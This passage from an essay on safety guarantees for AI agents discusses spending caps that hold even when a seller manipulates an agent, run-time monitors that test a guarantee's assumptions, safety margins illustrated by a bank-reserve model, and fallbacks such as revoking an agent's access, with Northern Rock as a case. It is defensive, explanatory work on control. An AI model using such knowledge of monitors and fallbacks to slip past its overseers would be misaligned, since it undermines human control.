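A guarantee for a closed subsystem can be valuable even when everything around it is open. The prepaid card caps what an agent can pay with it, no matter how a seller manipulates the agent, and we can prove this without modeling the seller. Every other way harm could occur, such as through a message the agent sends, needs its own limit or some other protection.

If a guarantee depends on assumptions about the outside world, a program can check those assumptions while the system runs. Ammann's thesis includes monitors that test whether new observations fit the mathematical model. In a comment on the reply to critiques, a critic calls run-time monitoring an excellent idea but says it would be pointless for anyone who believed they had a guarantee. That is true if the guarantee is unconditional, but a monitor can still help with a conditional guarantee by detecting when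 its conditions no longer hold.

But the warning has to come early enough. Suppose the bank's depositors become twice as sensitive, so that k rises from 3 to 6. If the reserve is at 8, the model predicts withdrawals of 1.6 a day, but they are actually 2.2. The monitor detects the error at once, but the bank can raise only 2 a day, so it can no longer stop the reserve from falling. If the reserve is at 9, withdrawals are 1.6 instead of the predicted 1.3, and the bank can still rebuild the reserve. A monitor therefore needs a safety margin. By never letting the reserve fall below 9, the bank could cope with any k up to 10, but it would have to keep at least 9 idle instead of the 6.7 its original model requires.

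A fallback can reduce the margin needed. With k = 3, an emergency loan of another 2 a day would let the bank hold steady at any level, even zero, because withdrawals never exceed 4. For a software agent, the fallback might be to revoke all its access, which works if no harm is already under way and stopping is safe.

People may also react to the fallback. In September 2007 the BBC reported that the British bank Northern Rock had asked the Bank of England for emergency support. The support was meant to keep the bank operating, but the next day depositors queued outside its branches to withdraw their savings. The run subsided only after the government guaranteed their deposits.
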